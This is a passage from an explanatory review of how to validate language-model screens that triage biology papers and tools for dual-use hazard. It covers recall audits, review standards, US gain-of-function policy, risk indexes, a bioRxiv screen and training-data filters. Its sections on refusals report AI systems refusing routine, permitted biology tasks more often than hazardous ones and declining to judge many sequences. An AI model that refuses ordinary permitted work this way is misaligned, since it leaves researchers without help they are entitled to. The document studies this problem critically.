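The simple formula assumes that the screens make independent errors. In the gaze review by Figalová and colleagues, described earlier, the lead found 262 of the eligible papers and the students found 260, with 212 in common. The formula gives a total of about 321 eligible papers, which implies that both missed about 11. The team's model screens found six such papers, and there may be a few more among the records nobody read in full, so the estimate is at least plausible.

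Two runs of GPT-5.4 on the same records found 261 and 262 eligible papers, with 247 in common. The formula gives a total of 277, which implies that the two runs together missed only one paper, but they missed at least 40. The runs agreed because they made the same mistakes, and the more two runs agree, the fewer missed papers the formula estimates.

Different language models also share many of their errors, so capture-recapture with two models will probably underestimate the misses. Pairing a model with people, or with a keyword search, should work better. Even then, a paper whose abstract doesn't mention the hazard is hard for every screen to catch, so it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum number of misses.

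### What the evidence-synthesis bodies require

Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which set standards for systematic reviews, published a joint position in October 2025 that allows the use of language models (Flemyng et al., 2025). Review authors may use AI if they can demonstrate that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. People must oversee its use, and the authors remain responsible for the result.

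Authors must also disclose any AI that makes or suggests judgements, including screening decisions. They should report the tool's name, version and date of use, what they used it for, how they validated it for this review, its limitations, and any interest they have in it. Where practical, they should also publish the prompts and outputs.

The four organisations support the aims of RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis), a set of three guidance papers. Thomas and Hair's *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* dates the first version to September 2024 and the three-paper version to summer 2025. By April 2026 the RAISE team had updated it twice more and submitted it to a journal. RAISE classifies AI screening as "requires validation within the review", so good results on other reviews are not enough. It also calls for developing a prompt on one set of data and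 evaluating it on another.

The April 2026 RAISE text calls the available criteria for stopping ranked screening early "largely overconfident", as quoted in *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a guide to the text by the software vendor Nested Knowledge.

None of this guidance fixes a required recall. *Right tool, right job* (Flemyng) says that every tool based on a language model currently needs either human verification or validation within the review, but that the field has not agreed on what counts as good enough. Cochrane therefore had to choose its own thresholds for CESAR, its evaluation of AI tools on about 15 review updates. *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that lets Cochrane drop poor tools and add new ones as results come in. Cochrane will stop using a screening tool if its measured recall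 is below 80%, or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for recall is below 95%.

Those numbers come from a survey of users. Gartlehner explains in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* that three-quarters expected more than 80%, and three-quarters expected less than 95%. The thresholds also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove the tool. A model that found seven of eight relevant records would pass both thresholds, although the lower end of the interval for its recall is only 53%. This standard is reasonable for deciding which tools deserve further study under supervision, but a team that wants to leave excluded hazards unread should require the lower end of the interval to reach its target.

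Madeyski and colleagues give the most detailed reporting rules. They ask researchers to publish all four counts (true and false positives and negatives) for every combination of model, prompt and review, which only seven of the 29 papers they examined did. Researchers should also report how often the model gave no usable answer and why, and send those items to people. A team that deploys a model should first validate it on a random sample of its own records. If the loss exceeds the limit set in advance, the team should change the prompt or model, or return the work to people. The current version of their paper adds a checklist for journal editors and a proposal to turn back papers that report only accuracy.

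Reporting of automated exclusions is often inadequate. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 reviews that used software to exclude records automatically, all published by Cochrane, Campbell or the journal *Environmental Evidence*. Of these, 57 gave no stopping rule, and only seven discussed possible biases or limitations. Since these publishers have written standards, private hazard screens will probably be no better documented unless funders or governments require it.

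### After the model or prompt changes

An audit result applies only to the procedure the team tested. Changing the model, the prompt or even the number of records per file can change recall, as the gaze review showed. Recall can also change without the team's involvement if a provider updates a model but keeps its name. In their checklist for choosing a tool, Flemyng and Lenkewitz ask whether it records the model version and prompts, and whether its performance can change over time. They advise against tools whose outputs nobody can monitor or audit.

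Hosted models occasionally give different answers to identical queries, even at their least random setting. CESAR will run each fully automated task ten times in one day to measure this variation. A hazard team could do the same with its planted items and saved papers, then compare a new version's results with the usual spread between runs.

Re-validation takes much less work if the team has kept its old items and labels, because it can run the new version on the batch it has already audited. Experts have already judged everything the old version flagged, so the team can see which known hazards the new version would lose. The old elusion sample still works for items that both versions exclude, because the sampled items in that group are a random selection from it. Experts only need to read the items that the new version flags and the old one did not.

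An old audit sample is not a fair test of a new version of the screen if the team used misses from that sample to rewrite the prompt. The new version will catch those hazards, but only a fresh sample can show whether it catches others like them. Old papers also become easier for newer models, which may have been trained on them and on later discussion of their dangers. So even with a large archive of labelled items, a team should keep sampling the new papers that the current version excludes.

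## Why hazard is harder to judge than eligibility

An audit depends on people who can recognise a hazardous item. Someone who reads a paper in full can usually tell whether it is eligible for a review, but not whether it is hazardous. To judge hazard, they have to estimate what another person could do with the paper, how much it adds to what is already public, and how bad the result could be. A language model that sees only an abstract has to make the same estimates with less information.

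### What the US policy asks a reader to decide

The main category that the United States Government bars from federal funding is "dangerous gain-of-function research", which means work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. To decide whether a proposal belongs there, a reader has to answer three questions:

1. Does the work involve a biological agent? The definition covers microorganisms, infectious material, toxins from living things, and synthetic versions that can cause disease or damage food, materials or natural resources.
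2. Does the work seek or achieve any of seven outcomes, or run a substantial risk of one? In general terms, these are making the agent more harmful, weakening immunity to it, helping it resist treatment or detection, helping it persist or spread, changing which hosts or tissues it infects, making hosts more susceptible, and recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.
3. Could there be "significant negative societal consequences"? Examples include an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals and trade losses in an important farm commodity.

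Readers can often answer the first question from an abstract. The second requires a forecast of how an experiment will turn out, and the third a forecast of what would follow outside the laboratory. Much of the classification depends on the third, because some of the seven outcomes are common in harmless work. For example, researchers may change which hosts an agent can infect so that they can study a human disease in mice. Under the policy, readers must also weigh any contribution to vaccines and treatments against the possible harm, so two similar experiments could be classified differently.

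Triage would mostly involve identifying a wider category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. An agency can fund this work only after an independent body reviews it and recommends that it go ahead. The government defines "potential" by what scientists with relevant expertise would generally expect to happen with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are possible but very unlikely. In effect, a model applying this definition has to predict what experts would think.

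Another category, international research of concern, depends more on where the work takes place and who does it. Software can check names and institutions against official lists, but a person still has to judge whether a country's oversight is adequate.

### Categories that change

The 2024 policy that this one replaced had two categories. The first, dual-use research of concern, covered work with listed agents and toxins that researchers could reasonably expect to produce one of a set of worrying outcomes. The second, pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, covered experiments likely to make a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or better at escaping immunity.

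In May 2025 an executive order suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and required a replacement policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the order's list of covered activities resembled the older outcomes for dual-use research of concern. It was unclear then whether the two categories would remain distinct. The July 2026 policy replaced both with a single definition. The National Institutes of Health's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) dates the policy's public release to 28 July.

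The policy gave agencies until mid-October 2026 to set up the independent review body and until mid-November to issue guidance to research institutions, which have until mid-January 2027 to create their own review panels. The 2025 suspension stays in force until each agency has issued its guidance and the review system exists.

The United States Government, in its summary of the policy, calls the earlier rules "complex and subjective" and the new one "a single, clear standard". The new policy is certainly simpler, but people must still judge what counts as "substantial risk" and "significant negative societal consequences". The change also makes old labels less useful. A team that had saved expert decisions under the 2024 policy could not simply test a screen against them now, because agent lists no longer set the scope. The eligibility criteria for a systematic review, by contrast, normally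 stay fixed until the review is finished.

### The Global Risk Index

The Global Risk Index, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in 2025, is probably the most systematic set of ratings for biological AI tools. They defined eight categories of tool, searched for examples, and assessed 57 leading ones. Each tool's overall rating combines its misuse-relevant capabilities (what it can do that would help someone cause harm) with its maturity and availability.

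Sources differ slightly on how many tools were first collected. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, gives 1,131, while *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) gives 1,107 for what appears to be the same search. The 57 finalists are about 5% of either total. RAND reports the number of red and amber ratings, which leaves 29 tools with neither rating.

| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 | Meaning |
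|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | High concern |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Needs case-by-case follow-up |
| Neither | 29 | 51% | No immediate action |

The team deliberately picked the most advanced tools, so the 23% rated red is not the prevalence among all new tools. If experts rated the other tools and found none red, the prevalence would be about 1.2%. The true figure is probably between the two, and precision changes a lot over that range, as the section on trade-offs showed.

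Including availability in a risk rating makes sense, but it complicates triage. A developer who releases the code of a restricted tool makes misuse easier without changing what the tool can do, so a rating can quickly go out of date. Including availability also affects how to interpret the index's best-known result. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 61.5% of the tools with high misuse potential (eight of 13) were fully open source. That is a concern, but open tools were presumably more likely to be on the red list because accessibility counted towards the rating.

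*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also reports that the index showed no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility. Developers do not seem to have restricted the more capable tools more often than the less capable ones, so a model shouldn't treat an open release as a sign that a tool is harmless.

### Different schemes measure different things

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes RAND's February 2026 risk-scoring tool as having two components. One assesses the capacity of whoever might attempt harm, and the other scores risk factors in a biological modification, such as whether it could increase transmission. The Global Risk Index, by contrast, scores a tool without first specifying who is using it.

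Changing the assumed user can reverse a hazard ranking. A clear explanation of a standard technique might greatly help a novice but not an expert, while an advanced design tool might do the opposite. Abstracts rarely identify possible users, so a team that wants comparable scores would have to choose an assumed user in advance, such as a trained biologist with an ordinary laboratory, and describe that user in the prompt.

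BioTIER, developed at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, tests whether chatbots refuse the right questions. It sorts biological information into a narrow set that could contribute to catastrophe, a broader dual-use set suitable for verified scientists, and a set that models should always discuss.

| Scheme | What it sorts | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| US policy | Research projects | Agent, likely outcome, consequences for society |
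| Global Risk Index | Biological AI tools | Capability, maturity, availability |
| RAND's risk-scoring tool | Actors and biological modifications | Actor's capacity, features of the modification |
| BioTIER | Requests for information | Potential impact, potential for misuse, scientific need |

A paper could rank high in one hazard scheme and low in another even if both were applied correctly. "Flag hazardous papers" is therefore an incomplete instruction, just as "find relevant studies" would be for a systematic review.

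### No agreed answer key

Even a team that picks one scheme and writes careful criteria needs correct answers to score the screen against. For hazard, those answers are expert opinions based on thin research. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes studies of how AI might increase biological risk as "nascent, often speculative in nature", or limited in their methods. It concludes that the language models and biological tools of the time posed no immediate risk. A year later, the Global Risk Index rated 13 tools red. The two findings can't be compared directly, because tools had improved in between and the teams asked different questions, but they show how much a hazard judgment can depend on who is asked and how.

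No published study seems to measure how often experts agree on which papers or tools are hazardous. The closest thing is the consensus process behind BioTIER. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 questions, which went through three rounds of expert review and stayed in only if the reviewers approved them by consensus. This process produces clear labels, but it tends to remove the borderline cases on which experts would disagree. Marshall and colleagues themselves describe the threshold of risk as currently a gradient. A screen that scored well on cases where experts agree could do much worse on papers that haven't been filtered this way.

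Even a little disagreement matters when hazards are rare. In the earlier example of 100 hazardous items among 100,000, suppose an expert who reads everything recognises 90% of the hazards and wrongly labels 0.5% of the harmless items as hazardous. The expert would label about 590 items hazardous, of which only 90 are. A perfect screen would flag only the 100 real hazards, but its recall measured against the expert's labels would be about 15% (90 of 590).

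Suppose that a second, equally good expert reads the same items and makes independent errors. The two would agree on 99% of items, but of the 590 items that each lists as hazardous, only about 84 would appear on both lists. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.14. Anyone who measures agreement between hazard experts should therefore report how far their lists of hazardous items overlap, because overall agreement will be high almost regardless of the overlap.

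In medicine, researchers can often check a disputed test against what later happens to patients, but confirmed misuse of published biology is far too rare to check hazard ratings this way. Even if nobody ever misused any of the 13 red tools, the calculation used for planted items, treating the tools as independent, would show with 95% confidence only that the chance of misuse was below about 21% per tool. The ratings could still be either right or far too alarmist. Successful precautions would make the evidence even harder to interpret, because if experts flag a tool and its developer then restricts it, the restriction may be why nobody misuses it.

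In their study of preprints, Sharma and colleagues looked for stable scores, but these don't show that a model is accurate either, because it can make the same mistake every time. The practical alternative is to have several experts label a sample separately before discussing it, then calculate the screen's recall both for items that most of them consider hazardous and for items that any of them does. If recall is high for both, the experts' disagreement matters less.

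### Alarming words and real hazards

Much research on dangerous subjects doesn't help anyone cause harm. Vaccine developers, outbreak investigators and antivenom makers all use words that would trigger a keyword filter. A good screen has to distinguish content that is only about a sensitive topic from content that would help someone cause harm.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 107 tasks. Of these, 61 were routine tasks adapted from published research, such as designing molecules that bind to a snake toxin, as antivenom researchers do. The other 46 were fictional requests that concealed a hazard. The study covered 16 combinations of a model and the software running it, and nearly all of them refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous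 ones.

The two refusal rates had a correlation of 0.91 across the combinations, so the systems differed mainly in how readily they refused, much like screens with the same ability but different thresholds. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the surface wording of a request triggered refusals.

The test is harsher than ordinary triage because its routine tasks generally contained many alarming terms, while the researchers wrote its hazardous tasks to avoid obvious ones. In a normal stream of papers, alarming words and real hazards probably occur together to some extent. Refusing a task is also a different decision from flagging it for an expert. Still, the test shows that a model's caution about biology is poor evidence that it can identify the hazardous parts.

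### Hazards that a description leaves out

The concealed hazards in that test were in attached data files. The request read like normal laboratory work, so an agent had to open a file and analyse its contents to find the hazard. Abstracts have the same limitation, since what matters most may be in a paper's supplementary data.

Developers usually describe what they built a tool for, but its other possible uses depend on details such as the training data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives the example of a leading genomic model whose developers designed its training data to exclude viruses known to infect humans. Two tools with nearly identical abstracts could therefore differ in capability because of a choice described only in the methods section, if anywhere, and working out what a tool can do may require running it.

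General language models do not reliably judge hazard from raw data. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) compared five language models with a specialised classifier on 200 protein sequences, half of them safe stand-ins for toxins. The classifier caught 63% of the stand-ins and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless sequences. Three of the language models cleared almost every stand-in they judged. A fourth caught 54% but wrongly flagged 12% of the harmless sequences. At that false-alarm rate, the classifier caught all the stand-ins. The fifth model often gave no verdict.

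The exact figures are uncertain. On a larger set of 844 sequences, the classifier caught 72% (confidence interval 43% to 89%) at a false-alarm rate of about 1%. The language models judged each sequence only once, and one of them caught most of the stand-ins it judged after catching nothing in an earlier measurement. But the gap between the classifier and the language models is wide enough that a general model shouldn't judge sequences.

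Abstracts are the kind of text language models handle best, but a harmless verdict on an abstract covers only its words. The hazard may depend on a sequence, structure or dataset. A sensible screen would label such items separately and send them to a specialised classifier or an expert without guessing.

### When the model declines to answer

In hazard triage, AI companies' safeguards may block the items that an expert most needs to see. Systematic reviewers rarely face this problem when they use a model to read, for example, trials of antidepressants. Most of the refusals that Wintermute and colleagues recorded came from the providers' filters, which acted before the model had reasoned about the task.

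The researchers also asked models only to judge whether each task should go ahead, which is closer to triage. In one setup, GPT-5.5 still refused 60% of the routine tasks, and two-thirds of those refusals came from the provider's filter. When requests got past the filters and models could reason about them, they sometimes identified hazards they had otherwise missed. GPT-5.5 and Grok identified between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks this way, compared with 13% when simply asked to do them. The evidence for this improvement is tentative because so few requests got past the filters.

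Missing answers can make a recall figure almost meaningless. In the sequence test, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a verdict on 82 of the 100 harmless sequences but only 29 of the 100 toxin stand-ins, and it flagged 11 of those 29. Its results depend on what a scorer does with the blanks:

| Unanswered sequences | Recall | Harmless sequences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the score | 38% | 0% |
| Counted as excluded | 11% | 0% |
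| Counted as flagged | 82% | 18% |

Ali and colleagues argue that the 38% does not reflect screening performance, because the model answered much less often when a sequence was a toxin stand-in. The refusals are therefore informative, and counting them as flags is by far the safest choice. But at the same rates, doing so would produce nearly 18,000 false flags in a stream of 100,000 items with 100 hazards.

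Models probably refuse ordinary abstracts far less often than toxin-like sequences, but a team should measure the refusal rate before relying on a screen. It should record refusals, technical failures and verdicts separately, as Ali and colleagues did. If refusals are common, the team may need to arrange special access with the provider or use a model it runs itself.

### Harmless items in combination

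A model triages items one at a time, but hazard can come from combining several. One paper might supply a method and another the data that makes the method useful, and neither might look worrying alone. This problem rarely arises in systematic reviews, because one study's eligibility seldom depends on what another study contains.

AI agents make tools easier to combine. The Frontier Model Forum describes agents that can plan, use external tools and carry out complex workflows on their own, and it pays particular attention to their use of biological tools. An agent could pass one tool's output to the next, so a tool with a modest purpose may matter as a step in a longer process. Zakaria makes the related criticism that fixed categories can miss risks when capabilities combine in new ways.

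Nobody can review every combination. The 57 tools in the Global Risk Index form 1,596 pairs, and a collection of 1,107 tools forms more than 612,000. It is more realistic to ask whether each new item removes an obstacle that earlier work left. To answer that, a model needs to know the state of the field, and the answer will change as the field does. There do not seem to be any figures on how often the hazard in published work comes from combinations, so the concern about them rests more on argument than on measurement.

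### Authors who understate the risk

The US policy gives researchers a reason to understate hazards, because declaring one creates a lot of extra work. Researchers must first write a risk-benefit analysis. If an agency is considering funding the proposal, they must also write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks, then wait for a review that may take 90 days. Approved projects are checked at least once a year.

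The government requires institutions to certify that proposals are accurate, so it must expect some false or mistaken statements. But the policy's checks and penalties don't show how often researchers understate hazards, and no published study appears to have measured this in proposals or abstracts.

An author can understate a hazard without lying, by describing an experiment in terms of its medical purpose and leaving the worrying result to the body of the paper. The author may do this only because colleagues write that way. Some authors will instead exaggerate what their tool can do, which would produce false alarms. But if wording gradually becomes more cautious after the policy takes effect, a screen validated on older abstracts could lose recall even though the model hasn't changed.

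The policy's random audits of negative statements could supply the missing measurement, because they amount to an elusion sample of the proposals that researchers declared harmless. If the independent review body audited a random quarter of a year's statements and found five proposals that researchers should have flagged, the best estimate for the whole year would be about 20. The audits would also produce a rare set of expert labels on real research, including some proposals whose risks researchers had played down. The policy requires the body to publish yearly reports on its recommendations, without sensitive details, but doesn't clearly require those reports to include audit results.

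### Results too sensitive to publish

Systematic reviewers are supposed to publish their lists of included and excluded studies, but a list of flagged papers or tools could also help people who want to misuse them. In the earlier worked example, about one flagged item in 23 was hazardous, so anyone who obtained the list would be spared most of the search. The list would be even more sensitive once experts had confirmed which items were hazardous.

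Researchers in this field already withhold such material. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the Global Risk Index does not name the tools it assessed. They also left their data linking tools to risks out of their public code. Wintermute and colleagues released two example tasks and restrict access to the full set of 107. RAND plans to limit the detailed assessments in its future observatory to trusted government users.

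Secrecy makes it harder to find out whether a screen works. Outside researchers can't test a model on the index's 13 red tools without knowing which they are, and they can't challenge a rating they haven't seen. Even if they had the names, a screen that caught all 13 would show only that its recall was at least about 79%, with 95% confidence. The open reporting that Madeyski and colleagues recommend for systematic reviews is only partly possible here. A team can publish its general criteria, the four counts, the number of refusals and the size of its audit sample without identifying any item. Checking the labels would require independent experts with confidential access.

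## Screening papers for dual-use content

The most detailed public attempt to triage papers for hazard is the bioRxiv study that Sharma and colleagues posted in May 2026. It shows that a small team can screen two years of preprints, but no experts have labelled the papers, so the number of hazardous ones the screen found or missed is unknown.

### How the bioRxiv screen worked

The screen used a keyword filter followed by a language model, and both saw only titles and abstracts.

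1. The team collected 52,713 English-language preprints from 2024 and 2025.
2. Software searched them for names of biological agents, technical procedures and policy terms. The terms came from the 2024 US policy and the control list of the Australia Group, a group of governments that coordinates export controls against chemical and biological weapons. The filter kept 2,361 preprints (4.5%) and set aside the other 50,352.
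3. The team took the 1,000 most recent of the 2,361.
4. GPT-4.1 scored each one from 0 (no evidence) to 5 (explicit evidence) on 17 criteria. It did this three times, with the criteria in a different order each time.
5. The team averaged the three scores and flagged a preprint if its average on any criterion was at least 3. This produced 232 flags.

Nine criteria covered outcomes associated with dual-use research of concern, and three covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The team devised the other five, which it calls governance criteria, to measure how much sensitive technical detail an abstract gives. The screen flagged 114 preprints on the dual-use criteria, 142 on the pathogen criteria and 53 on the governance criteria. Only 13 reached the threshold in all three groups.

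An abstract can score 3 without reporting anything dangerous. The scoring guide accepts "clear contextual evidence", which means the experiment's design suggests a concern that the abstract doesn't state. One of the pandemic criteria requires only that the research involve a pathogen that could spread widely among people, which is also true of much vaccine research. Since one criterion is enough, the screen can flag a paper for its subject alone. This probably happened often, because 86 of the 142 preprints flagged on a pandemic criterion didn't reach 3 on any of the nine dual-use outcomes.

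Averaging the scores makes it harder for a paper to be flagged. A preprint that scores 3, 3 and 2 averages 2.67 and gets no flag, although two of the three runs put it at the threshold. A team that cared most about recall would flag any paper that reached 3 in at least one run.

If the 1,000 recent preprints are typical of all 2,361, the full set would produce about 550 flags, or 1% of everything the team collected. Experts could manage to read that many, but it is much harder to establish whether the right papers were flagged.

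### Agreement between runs

Sharma and colleagues measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how much the runs disagreed with how much they would disagree by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The version they used counts a gap between scores of 1 and 5 as worse than a gap between 1 and 2. By the usual convention, 0.80 is good enough for firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones.

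For GPT-4.1, alpha ranged from 0.33 to just under 0.80 across the 17 criteria. Eight criteria reached 0.67, counting one at 0.668. The model was least consistent on two governance criteria about particularly sensitive kinds of detail (0.33 and 0.40), which are close to what an expert would most want to know.

Alpha, like kappa, is lower when few papers are flagged, but a low value is still informative. If two runs each flag 20 of 1,000 papers on a criterion and 10 papers are flagged in both, alpha is about 0.49, and half the papers flagged in one run are not flagged in the other.

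It is also unclear which criteria some of the values belong to, because the fourth to ninth criteria have different names in the reliability table than in the figures and the model's instructions. For example, one version of the sixth criterion concerns which tissues an agent infects, and the other concerns how it avoids the immune system. "Weaponisation" is the eighth criterion in the instructions and the ninth in the table, so its alpha is either 0.53 or 0.67.

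The team repeated the scoring with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and reports that ten of its criteria reached 0.67, but only five do in the table. The study is a preprint describing ongoing work and may be corrected, but until it is, these figures are not a sound basis for choosing criteria for a working screen.

### What the controls show

To check that GPT-4.1 wasn't finding hazard in every paper, the team had it score two sets of papers they expected to be harmless. One was a random 500 of the bioRxiv preprints that the keyword filter had excluded, and the other was a random 500 papers from arXiv, which mostly hosts physics, mathematics and computer science.

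| Papers | Average score over all 17 criteria |
|---|---|
| arXiv control | 0.001 |
| bioRxiv control | 0.020 |
| Keyword-filtered preprints, scored by gpt-oss-120b | 0.19 |
| Keyword-filtered preprints, scored by GPT-4.1 | 1.16 |

The order is what one would hope for, but the groups differ in subject as well as in any hazard they contain. A model that gave points for every mention of a dangerous pathogen would produce the same order, so the controls show only that the models recognise the topic. To test whether they recognise hazard, the team would need to compare the scores of papers that experts consider hazardous with those of harmless papers, such as vaccine trials and outbreak histories, that contain the same keywords.

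The team also compared each group with random scoring, in which every score from 0 to 5 is equally likely and the average is 2.5. All the groups differed from random scoring by far more than chance would explain, but so would a program that gave every paper a zero.

The gap between the two models is more worrying. On the same kind of papers, GPT-4.1's average was six times as high as gpt-oss-120b's. If both figures are right, the number of papers flagged depends heavily on which model a team chooses, and without expert labels the team can't tell which model is closer to the truth. Sharma and colleagues don't report how many papers gpt-oss-120b would have flagged.

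However, the figure of 1.16 may be wrong. In the team's chart of GPT-4.1's results, most scores were zero and few reached 1, which is hard to reconcile with an average above 1. The models returned only scores of 1 or more, and software filled in the zeros afterwards, so one average may have left them out. The study also doesn't make clear which model scored the controls. If it was gpt-oss-120b, the fair comparison is between 0.02 and 0.19, and there is no evidence of how GPT-4.1 treats ordinary biology.

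Two experts could each read all 232 flagged abstracts in about 40 hours, at ten minutes per abstract. This would give the first real estimate of the screen's precision. Sharma and colleagues list calibration against expert labels as future work.

### Auditing the keyword filter

The keyword filter removed more than 95% of the preprints before they reached a language model, so the recall of the whole screen cannot exceed the filter's. The team assumed the excluded papers were harmless and used 500 of them as a control. But those 500 are a random sample of the excluded papers, so they can also serve as an elusion sample, which estimates the share of excluded papers that the filter should have kept.

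The study doesn't report how many of the 500 papers would have been flagged, and the low average score isn't enough to work it out. An average of 0.020 over 17 criteria and 500 papers adds up to about 170 points. A flag needs at least 3 points on one criterion, so in principle as many as 56 papers could have been flagged.

If GPT-4.1 flagged none of the 500 papers sampled from the excluded pile, up to 0.6% of the pile could still deserve a flag by the rule of three, which is about 300 of the 50,352 preprints. About 550 flags are expected among the papers that the filter kept, so its recall could be as low as 64%. This is recall by GPT-4.1's own standard, and it doesn't account for hazards that the model would fail to recognise. Showing 95% recall by that standard would take a sample of about 5,200 excluded papers with no flags. If GPT-4.1 flagged one of the 500, the best estimate would be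 about 100 missed papers.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that string matching misses relevant papers that use different words, and they plan to replace it with a method that compares meanings. The filter is also out of date, because it searches for listed agents and US policy no longer depends on a list. According to an overview by CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, the policy's new definition also reflects the fact that information alone can contribute to serious harm.

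A keyword filter saves money, but a cheap language model could now do the same job. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of research on AI ethics and safety, first used a low-cost model to screen all 69,290 abstracts. The prompt told the model to keep a paper when unsure, because a later stage could remove a wrongly kept paper but not recover a lost one. The model kept 8,374 (12.1%), and only those were examined with a more detailed prompt. This cost about 81% less than using the detailed prompt on every abstract. The study did not screen for hazard, so it did not measure how many dangerous papers a cheap model would miss. It does show that a collection larger than the bioRxiv one no longer needs a keyword filter before the model.

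### Evidence from filters for AI training data

AI developers face a similar classification problem when they remove hazardous documents from language models' training data to keep the models from learning the contents. Sharma and colleagues suggest also using their screen for this. Some training-data filters have had more testing than any screen used on preprints.

The choice of words alone can greatly change how many papers a keyword filter removes. Meng and Zhang (2025), in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, applied three word lists to CORD-19, a large collection of papers about coronaviruses. A short list removed 0.46% of the records, a longer list of biosafety terms chosen by people removed 20.87%, and a combined list removed 70.40%. Meng and Zhang treat this as a trade-off between safety and usefulness, but they had no labels to show which papers were hazardous.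 The short list could therefore have missed nearly all the hazardous papers, or the longer ones could have removed thousands of harmless papers for no benefit.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) checked a word list against labels. They used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 of the papers that experts had collected for a public benchmark of dual-use biology, then dropped terms that were too common in general biology, which left 6,178. Their filter flagged any document containing at least two of the terms. They tested it on other papers from the same collection, on general biology papers, and on versions of both that a language model had rewritten as lectures, articles or exams. A second test added documents from the web.

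| Test set | Recall | Precision | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and rewritten versions | 98.0% | 58.3% | about 46% |
| The same, with web documents added | 98.2% | 44.0% | about 31% |

(The specificities follow from the published recall, precision and accuracy.)

A recall of 98% is impressive for a word list, but the test papers came from the same collection as the terms, so the result shows that the list finds more papers like the ones used to build it. The fall in precision in the second row is also less informative than it looks. The team took the web documents from those the list had already flagged, so every harmless one was bound to count as a false positive.

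The labels also mark a topic, as the bioRxiv controls do. The benchmark covers what its designers call proxy knowledge, which is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Even on this easier task, the list flagged more than half of the harmless documents in the first test. It flagged only about 8% of ordinary web documents, because most web pages have nothing to do with biology. A life-sciences journal or preprint server would be closer to the first test.

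To reduce false positives, O'Brien and colleagues passed some of the documents flagged by a word list to a small language model trained on labelled examples, and removed those scoring above 0.0105. If that score were a true probability, the threshold would imply that missing a relevant document is about 94 times as bad as removing a harmless one. In the final phase of training, the two stages together removed 4.96% of documents, compared with 9.36% for the word list alone. With a threshold of 0.5, they removed 2.02%.

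Benchmark scores give indirect evidence that the filters removed much of what they were meant to remove. On the harder questions, where guessing would score 25%, a model trained on unfiltered text scored 43%, and the models trained on filtered text scored between 34% and 37%. EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group behind the project, concludes in its *Deep Ignorance* blog post that filtering too little is a more common concern than filtering too much, because removing about a tenth of the training data did little harm to the models' general knowledge. That reasoning doesn't carry over to publishing, where wrongly flagging a harmless paper may hurt its author a good deal.

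*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared several ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had no labelled documents, so they used language models to write harmful and harmless ones. On this artificial test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted with written instructions did best, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) of 0.96. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94.

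The ranking changed on real training data. The small model alone made a good filter, but the filter stopped working when the team added the prompted model as a second step. An AI model trained on the resulting text showed slightly more knowledge of the harmful subjects than one trained on unfiltered text. Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ from the artificial ones, and that harm may be too nuanced to define in a simple prompt, whereas a trained model can learn it from examples.

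This is one experiment with an old model, and the effects were small. Even the best filter reduced accuracy on the harmful questions only from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. But the bioRxiv screen relies on the same approach, a general model with written criteria, and it hasn't been tested even on invented examples of hazardous abstracts. A high score on those would be weak evidence that a screen works on real ones.

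A document may be hazardous in only one passage. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) calls classifying whole documents too coarse and instead filters individual tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads. A hazard screen could similarly mark the sentence that caused each flag, which would save experts time. But Anthropic warns that some dual-use capabilities could be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

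### What publishers and funders have disclosed

Springer Nature is the clearest example of a publisher using AI to look for misuse. In *Authors, editors and peer reviewers supported with launch of new AI tool* (2025), the company announced software that checks 14 aspects of a manuscript before peer review, including "misuse threats". It was testing the tool on more than 100 journals and 100,000 submissions, with a person double-checking each result before a final decision. Hudson Reuss (2025) adds in *Harnessing AI to power research integrity* that the company would offer the tool to other journals once editors had evaluated it.

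Neither announcement defines a misuse threat, gives an error rate or reports how many manuscripts the tool flagged for this reason. The human check controls false positives, but it doesn't catch misses unless someone also reads a sample of the manuscripts that passed.

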